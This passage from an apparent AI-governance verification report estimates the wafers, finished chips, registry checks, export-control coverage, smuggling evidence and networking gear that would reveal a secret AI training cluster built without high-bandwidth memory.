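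Counting the total would therefore be a poor way to find the reference cluster even if it used HBM. At an assumed $15 per gigabyte, its memory would cost about $29 million, or 0.8% of the HBM that the four companies left over in 2025. The wafers for a cluster of GDDR cards, worked out below, would be about 0.04% of the leftover logic, making the logic signal roughly 20 times weaker than the already weak HBM signal. HBM is useful mainly because it has few buyers, so inspectors could follow individual shipments.

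### The reference run in wafers

A standard approximation gives the number of dies that fit on a wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's usable diameter and A is the die's area. The second term allows for incomplete dies around the edge. A 300 mm wafer has a usable diameter of about 294 mm if the outer 3 mm is lost, as Epoch AI assumes. It then fits about 60 H100 dies, at 814 mm² each, or about 66 of the 750 mm² dies used in the RTX PRO 6000, the GDDR card in the previous section.

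At a yield of 65%, near the middle of the range, 24,000 H100s need about 630 wafers and the 64,000 GDDR cards need about 1,490. The H100 figure includes a 3% loss in advanced packaging, where a failure also destroys the processor. The table gives this report's estimates for all the main designs.

| Hardware | Chips | Dies per wafer | Wafers at 85% yield | Wafers at 65% yield | Wafers at 50% yield | Share of 2025 output (65% yield) |
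|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, with HBM | 24,000 | 60 | 490 | 630 | 820 | 0.017% |
| RTX PRO 6000, GDDR | 64,000 | 66 | 1,140 | 1,490 | 1,940 | 0.039% |
| LPDDR stand-in | 153,000 | 146 | 1,230 | 1,610 | 2,100 | 0.042% |
| Groq 3, small SRAM chip | 54,000 | 56 | 1,130 | 1,480 | 1,930 | 0.039% |
| WSE-3, wafer-scale SRAM | 1,900 | 1 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 0.050% |

The WSE-3 figures are the same in every yield column because Cerebras builds spare cores into each wafer and routes around defective cores. The Groq figures use the upper limit on die area from the previous section, so the true number of wafers may be lower.

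Avoiding HBM more than doubles the number of wafers a cluster needs, but both numbers are tiny compared with global output. The world's foundries produce about 440 leading-edge wafers an hour, so the GDDR cluster would use less than three and a half hours of that output and the H100 cluster about an hour and a half.

Errors in estimated yield are much larger than that. If the true average yield were 66% and the inspector assumed 65%, the error over a year's output would be about 59,000 wafers, enough for nearly 40 of the GDDR clusters. By the 3.3σ rule, reliably detecting 1,490 missing wafers would require a standard error of about 450 wafers, or roughly one part in 8,500. Outside estimates are far less accurate. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put TSMC's 3-nanometer output for 2025 about 93,000 wafers below Epoch AI's figure, and Epoch AI considers the two estimates broadly consistent.

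The diverted wafers would be lost in the world total, but a balance for a single product could reveal them if its production run were small. If a company ordered 100,000 wafers a year of the GDDR card's processor, they would carry 6.6 million dies, and diverting the 64,000 that the cluster needs would change the apparent yield by only one percentage point. With an order of 10,000 wafers, the change would be almost ten points, which an expert might question but a difficult new process could explain. With 3,000 wafers, it would be more than 30 points, which would be very hard to explain.

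The delay between making and selling chips adds another error. Chips are sold about ten weeks after their wafers are finished, so if AI chips use a tenth of leading-edge output, about 73,000 wafers' worth of them have been made but not yet sold at any moment. Finished chips can also stay in stock much longer. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. A verifier would have to count these stocks at the start and end of each period, and could never fully reconstruct what companies had made and stored before the agreement.

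### What the foundry already knows

Inspectors with access to a foundry could get its output from production records instead of guessing it from revenue. Foundries track each batch of wafers through hundreds of steps, and the foundry or a testing company tests every die electrically before cutting the wafer, producing a map of which dies work. These maps show the yield of each wafer, which outsiders can only estimate.

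The map still depends on what counts as working. Manufacturers often switch off a faulty part of a large processor and sell the rest as a cheaper model, so a die that fails the test for one product may pass for another. A verifier would want to retest a random sample of the rejects as well as checking the successes, which is far easier than finding a 0.04% gap in world output. In the example with 100,000 wafers, about 2.3 million dies would fail at a yield of 65%. If 64,000 of those were working dies falsely recorded as failures, they would make up 2.8% of the rejects, and retesting about 110 rejects while they were still on the wafer would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

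Mask records would help show what the foundry is making. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and an advanced processor needs dozens of them. The foundry can't print a design without its mask set, which is expensive and normally useless for any other chip. A register listing each mask set with the designer's name, the die size and the number of wafers printed would break down the foundry's total wafer count by product. A secret AI processor would then either appear in the register or be printed on wafers that matched no entry.

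Inspectors could quickly shorten the list by checking die size. Phone processors are typically around 100 mm², so the 750 mm² die of the GDDR card would stand out, as would any wafer that left the factory uncut for Cerebras. But server processors and networking chips can also be large, so inspectors would still have to examine the design, perhaps for the repeated blocks of circuits that multiply matrices.

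A foundry may find it hard to tell which of its wafers hold AI chips. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, notes in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that contracts can stop a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance can be difficult to judge from the file anyway. A treaty could override the contracts, but judging performance from the file would still be difficult. The agency preferred two cruder measures, the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. A foundry knows the process immediately and can confirm the transistor count with the company that packages the chip.

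The main weakness of design records is that an HBM-free cluster may not need a secret design. The RTX PRO 6000 uses the same processor as Nvidia's top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090. A register would list that processor as a lawful product with a large market, and every wafer would match an entry. The foundry's records could show how many of these processors exist, but only a check on where the finished cards went could show that 64,000 of them were in one cluster. Design records are therefore strong evidence that nobody has made a new, purpose-built accelerator, but only weak evidence that nobody has diverted existing ones.

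### The US foundry rule

The United States already requires some checks of this kind, though for export control rather than arms control. The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 covers logic chips made with 16/14-nanometer or more advanced processes. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that it is a restricted data-center processor that may need a license. The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways:

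- The chip's designer is on a list of approved companies, or is an "authorized" designer from Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries, with no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside those embargoed countries, and attests that the transistor count is below a limit.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

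The basic limit is 30 billion transistors per package, but for packages without HBM it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. Even so, the rule is stricter on HBM-free chips than the guidance it replaced, under which a foundry had to be suspicious only of products with both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the change as an expansion of the controls.

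The transistor count is an approximation, calculated by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into each square millimeter. At an assumed 140 million per square millimeter, the GDDR card's processor would count as having 105 billion transistors, about three times the 2027 limit. A chip at that limit would be about 250 mm². If it were as fast for its size as the GDDR card's processor, the reference run would need about 190,000 of them, with roughly the same total silicon area as the GDDR processors. Such a limit can force a cluster to use more and smaller chips, but it doesn't reduce the silicon available.

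The foundry rule is still in force, and recent changes have mostly tightened it. The government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same week, but Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirms that the foundry rule survived. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that date, an authorized designer will keep its status only if it has applied, and only for 180 days.

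A more important change took effect on November 19, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the ways that some designers can overcome the presumption. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that the two routes based on counting transistors are now closed to designers located in, or with a parent company in, China, Russia and other countries of concern, as well as Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers now need to be approved or authorized themselves. The aim is to stop Chinese-owned shell companies in Southeast Asia from ordering AI chips in pieces that each fall below the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes narrower routes, and neither account mentions a change to the limits for HBM-free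 chips.

A treaty verifier could borrow parts of this system. Foundries must report the designer, product name and quantity of each restricted chip they make for authorized designers every quarter, which is close to the register described above. But the rule depends on trusting companies that the US government has vetted. Nvidia, Intel and Cerebras are all approved designers, so the makers of nearly every HBM-free product in the previous section can skip the transistor test. That exemption makes sense for a government worried about exports to China, but it would not satisfy China in an agreement that also constrained the United States. Enforcement at home may be uneven too. One member of Congress has called on the government to enforce a chipmaker due-diligence rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

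### The dies that reached Huawei

The rule was a response to a failure of US restrictions, which had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC had made a key processor die inside Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators. The dies appear to have come through Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered about $500 million worth of wafers as if for its own products. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

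At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, the order would have been about 50,000 wafers. That is more than 30 times as many as the GDDR reference cluster needs, although each wafer carried less computing power because TSMC made it with an older process. A material balance at TSMC would still have shown no discrepancy, because the false information was about who would use the dies, and TSMC had recorded the wafers and shipped them to the customer named on the order.

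Continuing the balance past the foundry might have caught the problem earlier. If Sophgo had been required to show which of its products contained the dies, it would have struggled to explain why there were none. The current rule might also have stopped the order, because a Chinese company can't be an authorized designer and a large data-center processor would probably exceed 30 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognizes a related risk when a foundry delivers unpackaged dies, because a customer can order a die just below a limit and have another company assemble it into a more powerful product.

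TechInsights found the dies by examining a finished accelerator, which gave it evidence independent of the order records. A verifier could do the same routinely by buying or requesting samples of declared chips and matching the dies to the mask register. This works well for products on sale but would not help with an accelerator that its owner kept inside an undeclared site.

### When the foundry's own records are in dispute

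In the Huawei case, TSMC was deceived and had reasons to cooperate afterwards. A verifier in China might face a foundry, a chip designer and a government that all had an interest in understating production. The most advanced Chinese foundry, SMIC, makes 7-nanometer-class processors without the newest lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China. It uses older machines to print the finest layers in several exposures, which is slower and tends to lower the yield.

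Public figures on this production are poor. TSMC reports its revenue by process every quarter, but SMIC publishes nothing comparable for its most advanced processes. Epoch AI's totals cover only the 3 to 5 nanometer class, so they omit 7-nanometer wafers. Even within that class, Epoch AI assumes only that TSMC has between 85% and 95% of capacity, which leaves anywhere from 180,000 to 610,000 wafers a year for Samsung, Intel and every Chinese producer combined.

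Official estimates of finished chips are also uncertain and go out of date quickly. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Many analysts expected considerably more. Even Kessler's figure is about eight times the number of H100s in the reference cluster, so the disputed estimates are all much larger than the number of chips a verifier would need to find.

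An older process would not prevent China from building an HBM-free cluster. As a rough guide, the reference run would need 208,000 RTX A6000s, an older card with an 8-nanometer processor. Each processor has an area of 628 mm², so about 82 fit on a wafer, and the cluster would need about 5,100 wafers at a yield of 50% or 8,500 at 30%. A plant that produced 10,000 wafers a month could make them in two to four weeks. The wafer total is eight to thirteen times the H100 cluster's 630, mainly because the older cards are much slower, but it is still small for a commercial foundry.

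Lithography machines offer a check that doesn't depend on the foundry's word, since inspectors can count them. They set a ceiling on output:

maximum wafers = machines × exposures per hour × operating hours ÷ exposures per wafer

As an illustration with round numbers, a machine that makes 250 exposures an hour for 7,000 hours a year could pattern about 44,000 wafers a year if each wafer needs 40 exposures. It would finish the wafers for the A6000-style cluster in six to ten weeks. Counting the machines would therefore show whether a country could make the chips, but not whether it had made them.

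To learn that, inspectors would need to see how the foundry used its machines. They could compare the machines' exposure logs with the mask register, watch the production line with cameras, and pull wafers at random to check that the pattern matches the declared design. The draft treaty described earlier would require a factory that refused monitoring to stop making AI chips, so a refusal would at least count as evidence. The hardest case is a small, undeclared production line, because its wafers would appear in no foundry's records and the verifier would have to find the plant, its machines or the chips themselves.

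## Would the finished chips be noticed on their way to a data center?

A verifier would probably notice the finished chips if a registry tracked every card of the relevant models from the factory, and probably wouldn't otherwise. Finished chips have serial numbers, prices and buyers, and a cluster without HBM usually needs more chips than one with it. But today's chip accounting mostly leaves out accelerators without HBM, and US export rules exempt many of them if their makers sell them for gaming or workstations. Unit counts and prices below without a named source are this report's estimates.

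### The records a chip leaves

A packaging company mounts each working die on a base that connects it to a circuit board, then seals and tests it. The tester can write a permanent identifier into the chip and log the result, which gives a verifier the first exact count of usable chips. For accelerators with HBM, this count comes mostly from TSMC's CoWoS plants. A GDDR processor needs only ordinary packaging, which many more companies offer. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved 24 packaging and testing companies in its January 2025 foundry rule alone, so inspectors would have to collect logs from many more places.

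The next company solders the processor and its memory to a card or installs them in a server. Nvidia leaves much of this work to others. Epoch AI cites an estimate that H100 servers Nvidia packaged itself brought in about 20% of its data-center revenue in 2023, with most of the rest coming from servers assembled by companies such as Dell and Supermicro. Nvidia's sales records therefore often list the assembler instead of the final user. Gaming and workstation cards also pass through wholesalers and shops, so the designer may never learn who bought them.

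Shipping adds invoices, insurance papers and customs declarations. If an AI chip needs a US export license, the exporter must also state the shipment's total computing performance, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reprints trade rules. The customs and export paperwork exists only when the chips cross a border. A cluster in the country that assembles the cards might leave only domestic invoices.

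Technicians at the data center can take weeks or months after delivery to unpack and connect the servers. The operator may then contact the manufacturer for software or warranty service, but an isolated site can run without doing so. To find out where the cards ended up, inspectors need a record of each transfer.

### How a chip registry works

A chip registry is a database with one entry per chip, giving its identifier, model, owner and location. The testing company opens the entry, and every later holder confirms receipt. The verifier can then calculate a material balance for finished chips:

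chips unaccounted for = chips registered − chips confirmed at declared sites − chips confirmed in stock or transit − chips confirmed destroyed

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend relying more on this kind of tracking than on searches for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow, secret sites are hard to find, and training could be distributed. Inspectors would locate each chip once, then monitor it through visits and cameras or through location reports from the chip itself.

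For a location report, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so the distance is at most:

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Someone who extracted the key could reply from elsewhere, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem. A chip in a warehouse can't reply, so Avellar (2026) finds in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method shows little during shipping and storage. If a registered chip doesn't reply, inspectors at least have a reason to visit, but they get no such warning about an unregistered chip.

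A registry can work the same way for chips without HBM, but inspectors can no longer check it against deliveries of HBM stacks. The RTX PRO 6000, the GDDR workstation card from the earlier estimates, has 32 ordinary memory chips, so a cluster of 64,000 cards would contain about 2 million. That is perhaps 0.6% of what gaming cards use in a year, too little to notice in memory sales. The registry would depend more on honest test logs and on the foundry records that inspectors could compare with them.

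Koopmanschap and Barten note that older and general-purpose chips may also lack the security features that remote checks need. Inspectors would have to examine those chips in person or attach separate hardware to them.

### Which chips would the rules cover?

A registry has to start with a definition of the chips it covers. The US export-control definition uses computing performance, so it covers many HBM-free chips. In October 2023, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the older test with two categories, known as 3A090.a and 3A090.b. They rely on a quantity called total processing performance (TPP):

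TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

TPP works like the draft treaty's second measure of speed, so a chip's score barely depends on the number format. Neither formula includes memory. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

As written in 2023, category .a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. The density test stops a maker from avoiding the rule by selling small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine. Category .b covers some slower or less dense chips.

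The important exemption is for chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, which the definition excludes unless their TPP reaches 4,800. Chips at or above that level remain controlled, but exporters can often use a license exception, sometimes after notifying the government. The table applies these tests to the hardware from the earlier estimates.

| Hardware | TPP | Performance density | Treatment under the 2023 definition |
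|---|---|---|---|
| H100, with HBM | 15,800 | 19 | Controlled |
| RTX PRO 6000, GDDR | 8,100 | 11 | Controlled, with a possible exception for non-data-center versions |
| LPDDR stand-in | 3,400 | 9 | Controlled only if meant for data centers |
| RTX A6000, older GDDR card | 2,500 | 4 | Controlled only if meant for data centers |
| WSE-3, wafer-scale SRAM | 200,000 | 4 | Controlled |
| Groq 3, small SRAM chip | 9,600 | at least 11 | Controlled |

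The definition has covered products without HBM in practice. When the rule came out, Nvidia told investors that the rule covered the L40 and L40S, two data-center cards that use GDDR memory, and even the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

Memory does affect other parts of US policy, such as the transistor limits in the foundry rule. A January 2026 policy also lets officials consider some sales to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. The GDDR cards here meet both conditions, which can make a license easier to get but doesn't remove them from the definition.

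A treaty could keep the performance test and drop the market exemption. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a combined TPP of about 253,000, and 32 RTX PRO 6000s or 103 RTX A6000s would exceed it. Limiting the combined total works better than limiting each chip, because a developer can train on many slow chips. The drawback is that a registry would have to include cards that ordinary people and small companies own.

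### The lawful sales around the cluster

Nvidia's data-center business brought in $115.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI uses 88% as that business's typical share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, which leaves nearly $16 billion for everything else. According to Nvidia's accounts, gaming brought in about $11 billion and workstation graphics about $1.9 billion. If gaming processors sold for an average of $250, Nvidia sold roughly 44 million of them.

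Most of those processors are too slow to be attractive for training. Nvidia halves the speed of its current top gaming card, the RTX 5090, in the mode that training usually needs, which leaves it at about 210 trillion operations per second. The reference run would take about 153,000 RTX 5090s at 30% utilization. If 2% of gaming processors are top models, Nvidia sells about 880,000 top models a year.

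Sales of data-center cards with GDDR are harder to establish. Epoch AI mentions an analyst's forecast of $2 billion to $3 billion in L40 sales for 2023. If each card sold for $8,000, that would be 250,000 to 375,000 cards. The reference run would need about 178,000.

| Product | Approximate lawful sales in a year | Needed for the reference run | Share of a year's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, with HBM | 2.7 million (2024) | 24,000 | 0.9% |
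| L40, GDDR data-center card | 250,000–375,000 (2023 forecast) | 178,000 | 47–71% |
| Nvidia workstation cards | $1.9 billion (year to January 2025) | 64,000 RTX PRO 6000s, about $0.5 billion | 27% |
| Top gaming cards | 880,000 | 153,000 | 17% |
| All Nvidia gaming processors | 44 million | 153,000 | 0.3% |

These rough comparisons suggest that the H100 cluster would be a much smaller share of its product's sales than any of the GDDR clusters would be of theirs, although workstation sales have grown since the year in the table. Large lawful sales of graphics hardware would therefore hide a GDDR cluster less well than they seem to, as long as the verifier can see sales by model. The annual share would fall if a buyer accumulated cards over several years.

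Lawful trade in other HBM-free designs is much smaller. Intel's LPDDR card, Crescent Island, isn't due until 2027, so an early order for 100,000 would be a large share of its launch sales. Cerebras is the only seller of its wafer-scale systems, and the cluster's price of nearly $5 billion would be hard to overlook in the company's accounts. Nvidia doesn't appear to publish unit sales for the Groq 3.

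The number of buyers matters more than the number of cards. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the computing power it tracked at the end of 2025. Inspectors could therefore ask these five companies about most of the world's dedicated AI chips, but gaming cards have millions of owners, many of whom have sold, broken or lost theirs.

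Suppose 5% of all cards are missing for innocent reasons. In a registry of one million workstation cards, diverting 64,000 would raise the missing share to about 11%, and inspectors could usually detect the increase by trying to find about 210 cards chosen at random. In a registry of 44 million gaming processors, diverting 153,000 would raise the missing share to only 5.3%. Inspectors would need to check nearly 50,000 and know almost exactly what share was missing for innocent reasons. A registry could realistically cover workstation and server cards, but for gaming cards it would probably have to concentrate on bulk buyers.

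### Does a larger cluster leave a larger trail?

A larger cluster leaves more physical traces, though it may cost less. With eight cards per server, the GDDR cluster would need 8,000 servers, compared with 3,000 for the H100s. Each server needs a chassis, power supplies and delivery, so more suppliers could report an unusual customer.

The payment would be less revealing. At an assumed $8,000 each, 64,000 RTX PRO 6000s would cost about $510 million, while the H100s would cost nearly $800 million. A bank that watched only for very large payments to chip companies would be more likely to notice the H100 order.

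Staffing would grow with the number of servers, but only modestly. If installing and testing a server takes four hours, the GDDR cluster would take 32,000 hours, or about 16 person-years, compared with six for the H100s. A few dozen technicians could do the work in several months. They would be potential witnesses, but they could easily believe they were building an ordinary graphics or inference center.

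On balance, the extra units should help a verifier who can connect the purchases to one owner. If the purchases are spread among many apparent buyers, so are the extra units, and each buyer can look ordinary.

### How Epoch AI traces chips to owners

The best public account of who owns AI chips comes from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to particular companies. Of the rest, Chinese owners as a group hold 1.12 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners hold 3.36 million.

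This tracing is a financial estimate and doesn't use serial numbers. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips by dividing the company's revenue from AI computing by estimated prices. It then allocates the chips among customers using Nvidia's statements that its largest customers provide about half of data-center revenue, analysts' estimates of each customer's share, and the customers' own spending. For xAI it uses the capacity of known data centers, and for the cloud company CoreWeave it uses securities filings. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies.

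The method is good enough to show which companies dominate AI computing, but far too coarse to find one cluster. Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. An error of one percentage point in one customer's share would be about $1 billion, or 36,000 H100s at Epoch AI's estimated average price, which is one and a half reference clusters. Most of the 90% intervals for chip sales in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also span a factor of about two.

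Knowing who owns the chips doesn't tell us where they are either. Epoch AI has found the facilities that house about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though that project looked only for large sites.

The estimates mostly exclude chips without high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI covers flagship AI accelerators from a few large designers and leaves out gaming cards. It rounds L40 sales down to zero because so little information is available, so any L40 revenue ends up in its H100 total. If the $2 billion to $3 billion forecast was right, the method would have counted revenue from those GDDR cards as roughly 65,000 to 100,000 H100s that didn't exist.

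CoreWeave's history shows this gap is real. At the end of 2022 the company had 17,000 graphics processors in its data centers. Epoch AI infers from their low power use that they were a mixture that included RTX cards, A40s and L40s, all of which use GDDR. It leaves that year's fleet out of its estimate of world computing power because the mixture is unclear and the fleet is too small to affect the total. That is sensible for such an estimate, but a verifier would be looking for this kind of fleet.

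### What chip smuggling shows about tracking

Smuggling is a harder test because smugglers try to avoid notice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 27 times the size of the reference H100 cluster. These were conspicuous chips with HBM, already under export controls, so monitoring a particular kind of memory doesn't guarantee that anyone tracks the finished chips.

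Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. One starts with indictments and news investigations into chips that left lawful channels. Those cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected cases. It assumes that investigators detect about 25% of diverted computing power, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. The 25% is an informed guess based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

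For the other method, which is based on China's gray market, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the sellers. For example, 70 sellers moving 2,000 chips each would account for 140,000 chips a year. If 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers, the total would be about 171,000. The actual calculation uses wide ranges for all these inputs and gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. Epoch AI combines the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion cases because indictments often state quantities.

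Neither method currently covers HBM-free accelerators. The chips Epoch AI names in its cases are A100s, H100s and B200s, all of which use HBM. The methods could also cover GDDR cards that are illegal to export, since smuggling those can also lead to indictments and attract gray-market sellers. They couldn't measure sales of exempt cards, because prosecutors can't bring charges over a lawful sale and buyers have no reason to use a smuggler.

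The individual cases are more encouraging, because investigators found clues unrelated to memory. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a company that then passed many of them to China. According to the indictment, the company lacked the space to store or use so many servers. A verifier could compare any customer's purchases with its buildings and power supply, whatever chips the servers contained.

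The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, closely resembles the material balance a registry would calculate. According to news reports quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is close to the number of cards in the GDDR reference cluster. It doesn't prove smuggling, since the missing processors could be in storage or at another site. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings as of December 1, although officials had begun examining the company in 2024.

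In early December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to Congress that some of the company's chips had probably reached China (Associated Press, *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted*, 2026). He said Nvidia hadn't known. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that lawmakers want to see what the government had told the company about Megaspeed. A treaty would need to specify who must report a discrepancy and how soon.

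### Could chip tracking start soon?

The United States may soon require some of this tracking. The Chip Security Act would make exporters of advanced AI chips have a way to check that the chips haven't gone to a prohibited destination. The options include inspections, company attestations and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately said the company could meet them.

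Congress hasn't passed the bill yet. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed before joining the package.

The inspections could be weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the March version allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or unannounced, so an owner might have time to prepare. That version also gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. Avellar describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and suggests that accredited private auditors could do some of the inspections.

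For HBM-free chips, the bill's coverage may be the larger problem. The version introduced in 2025 defined the products it covers by export-control category, including 3A090, so it would also exempt slower chips that makers don't sell for data centers. It also applies to exports, so it wouldn't track a card that an American company bought and installed in the United States. A treaty could use the same identifiers, location checks and auditors, but it would need to cover domestic sales and workstation cards too.

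## Would purchases of switches and optical transceivers reveal the cluster?

Even if a registry missed the cards, the builder would still have to buy the equipment that connects them. Thousands of chips can train one model only if they exchange data quickly, which requires network cards, switches and optical modules. One cluster would need less than half a percent of a year's fast optical modules, so its purchases probably wouldn't be noticeable in market totals, but they might show up in a supplier's list of customers. Calculations below without a named source are illustrative estimates.

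### Why training chips exchange data

A trillion-parameter model is too big for one chip, so developers split it across many. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su et al., 2026) describes the main methods. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different range of the model's layers, and neighboring groups pass intermediate results along. Tensor parallelism divides individual matrix multiplications, so the chips must combine partial results several times in every layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, developers can also put the experts on different chips and send each token to the chips that hold the experts selected for it.

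Developers then run many copies of the split model, each on different training data. Every copy calculates its own gradient, and the chips have to combine these gradients before they change the parameters, or the copies would drift apart. In a common method, each chip sends about twice the size of its share of the gradient:

bytes sent per chip per update ≈ 2 × 2 bytes × parameters ÷ chips per copy

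If 256 chips hold one copy of a trillion-parameter model, each sends about 16 GB per update. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 GB per second, so the exchange takes about 0.3 seconds, a fairly small fraction of the around 10 seconds an update takes in the reference run.

Tensor parallelism is more demanding. During training, a standard layer performs about 72H² operations per token, where H is the number of values the model uses to represent a token. If t chips share the layer, each sends about 16H(t − 1)/t bytes per token. Dividing the second figure by each chip's share of the first gives:

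bytes sent per operation ≈ 2(t − 1) ÷ 9H

With eight chips and H at 16,000, an H100 doing 396 trillion useful operations per second would send about 38 GB per second. That would use more than three quarters of a 400-gigabit link's capacity, and the chips would often have to wait for data. The dedicated links between H100s in a server carry about 450 GB per second in each direction, so the same traffic would use less than a tenth of their capacity.

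Clusters therefore have two kinds of network. The scale-up network consists of the fast links within a group of chips, and the larger scale-out network joins the groups. A scale-up group was once a single server, but Xu and colleagues note that it can now extend across several racks.

### What the network is made of

A network card connects a server, or sometimes a single accelerator, to the scale-out network. A switch receives data through one port and forwards it through another toward its destination. An optical transceiver turns electrical signals into light and back, and each end of a fiber link needs one.

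Copper cables are cheaper, but at these speeds they reach only a few meters, so they mostly connect equipment in the same rack or in neighboring racks. Google's newest AI chips use copper for short links and optics between racks, according to I-Connect007's *Google’s High-Speed Interconnect Architecture to Push 800G+ Optical Transceiver Share Past 60%*.

The number of switches depends on the number of endpoints and the number of ports on each switch. Suppose N endpoints must all be able to send at full speed at once. Each connects to a port on a first-tier switch. To avoid a bottleneck, the first tier needs another N ports facing upward, and the second tier needs N ports to receive those links. A full two-tier network therefore has 3N switch ports. A third tier adds N upward ports on the second tier and N ports at the top, for a total of 5N.

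If each switch has k ports, a network with two tiers of switches can connect at most k²/2 endpoints, and one with three tiers can connect at most k³/4. A switch chip with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second can provide 128 ports at 400 gigabits per second each, enough for 8,192 endpoints in two tiers or about 524,000 in three.

Each optical link needs a transceiver at each end. A two-tier network connecting N endpoints has 2N links, so it needs 4N transceivers if every link is optical. A three-tier network has 3N links and needs 6N transceivers. Using copper between the endpoints and the first switches reduces either total by 2N.

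### The reference run's network

The table applies these formulas to the clusters described earlier. All four rows use 51.2-terabit switch chips.

| Hardware | Links into the network | Tiers | Switch ports | Switch chips | Transceivers, all optical | Transceivers, copper first link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one link per chip | 24,000 at 400 gigabits | 3 | 120,000 | 940 | 144,000 | 96,000 |
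| RTX PRO 6000, one link per eight-card server | 8,000 at 400 gigabits | 2 | 24,000 | 190 | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| RTX PRO 6000, one link per card | 64,000 at 400 gigabits | 3 | 320,000 | 2,500 | 384,000 | 256,000 |
| WSE-3, four links per system | 7,600 at 800 gigabits | 2 | 22,800 | 360 | 30,400 | 15,200 |

The two GDDR rows use the same cards, but their transceiver counts differ by a factor of 12. In the smaller network, eight cards share one link, so combining gradients takes about 2.5 seconds per update instead of 0.3. A developer could hide some of that delay by sending data while the cards keep calculating. A mixture-of-experts model would probably slow down more, because its tokens also have to travel between servers. A working cluster's transceiver count probably falls between those in the two rows.

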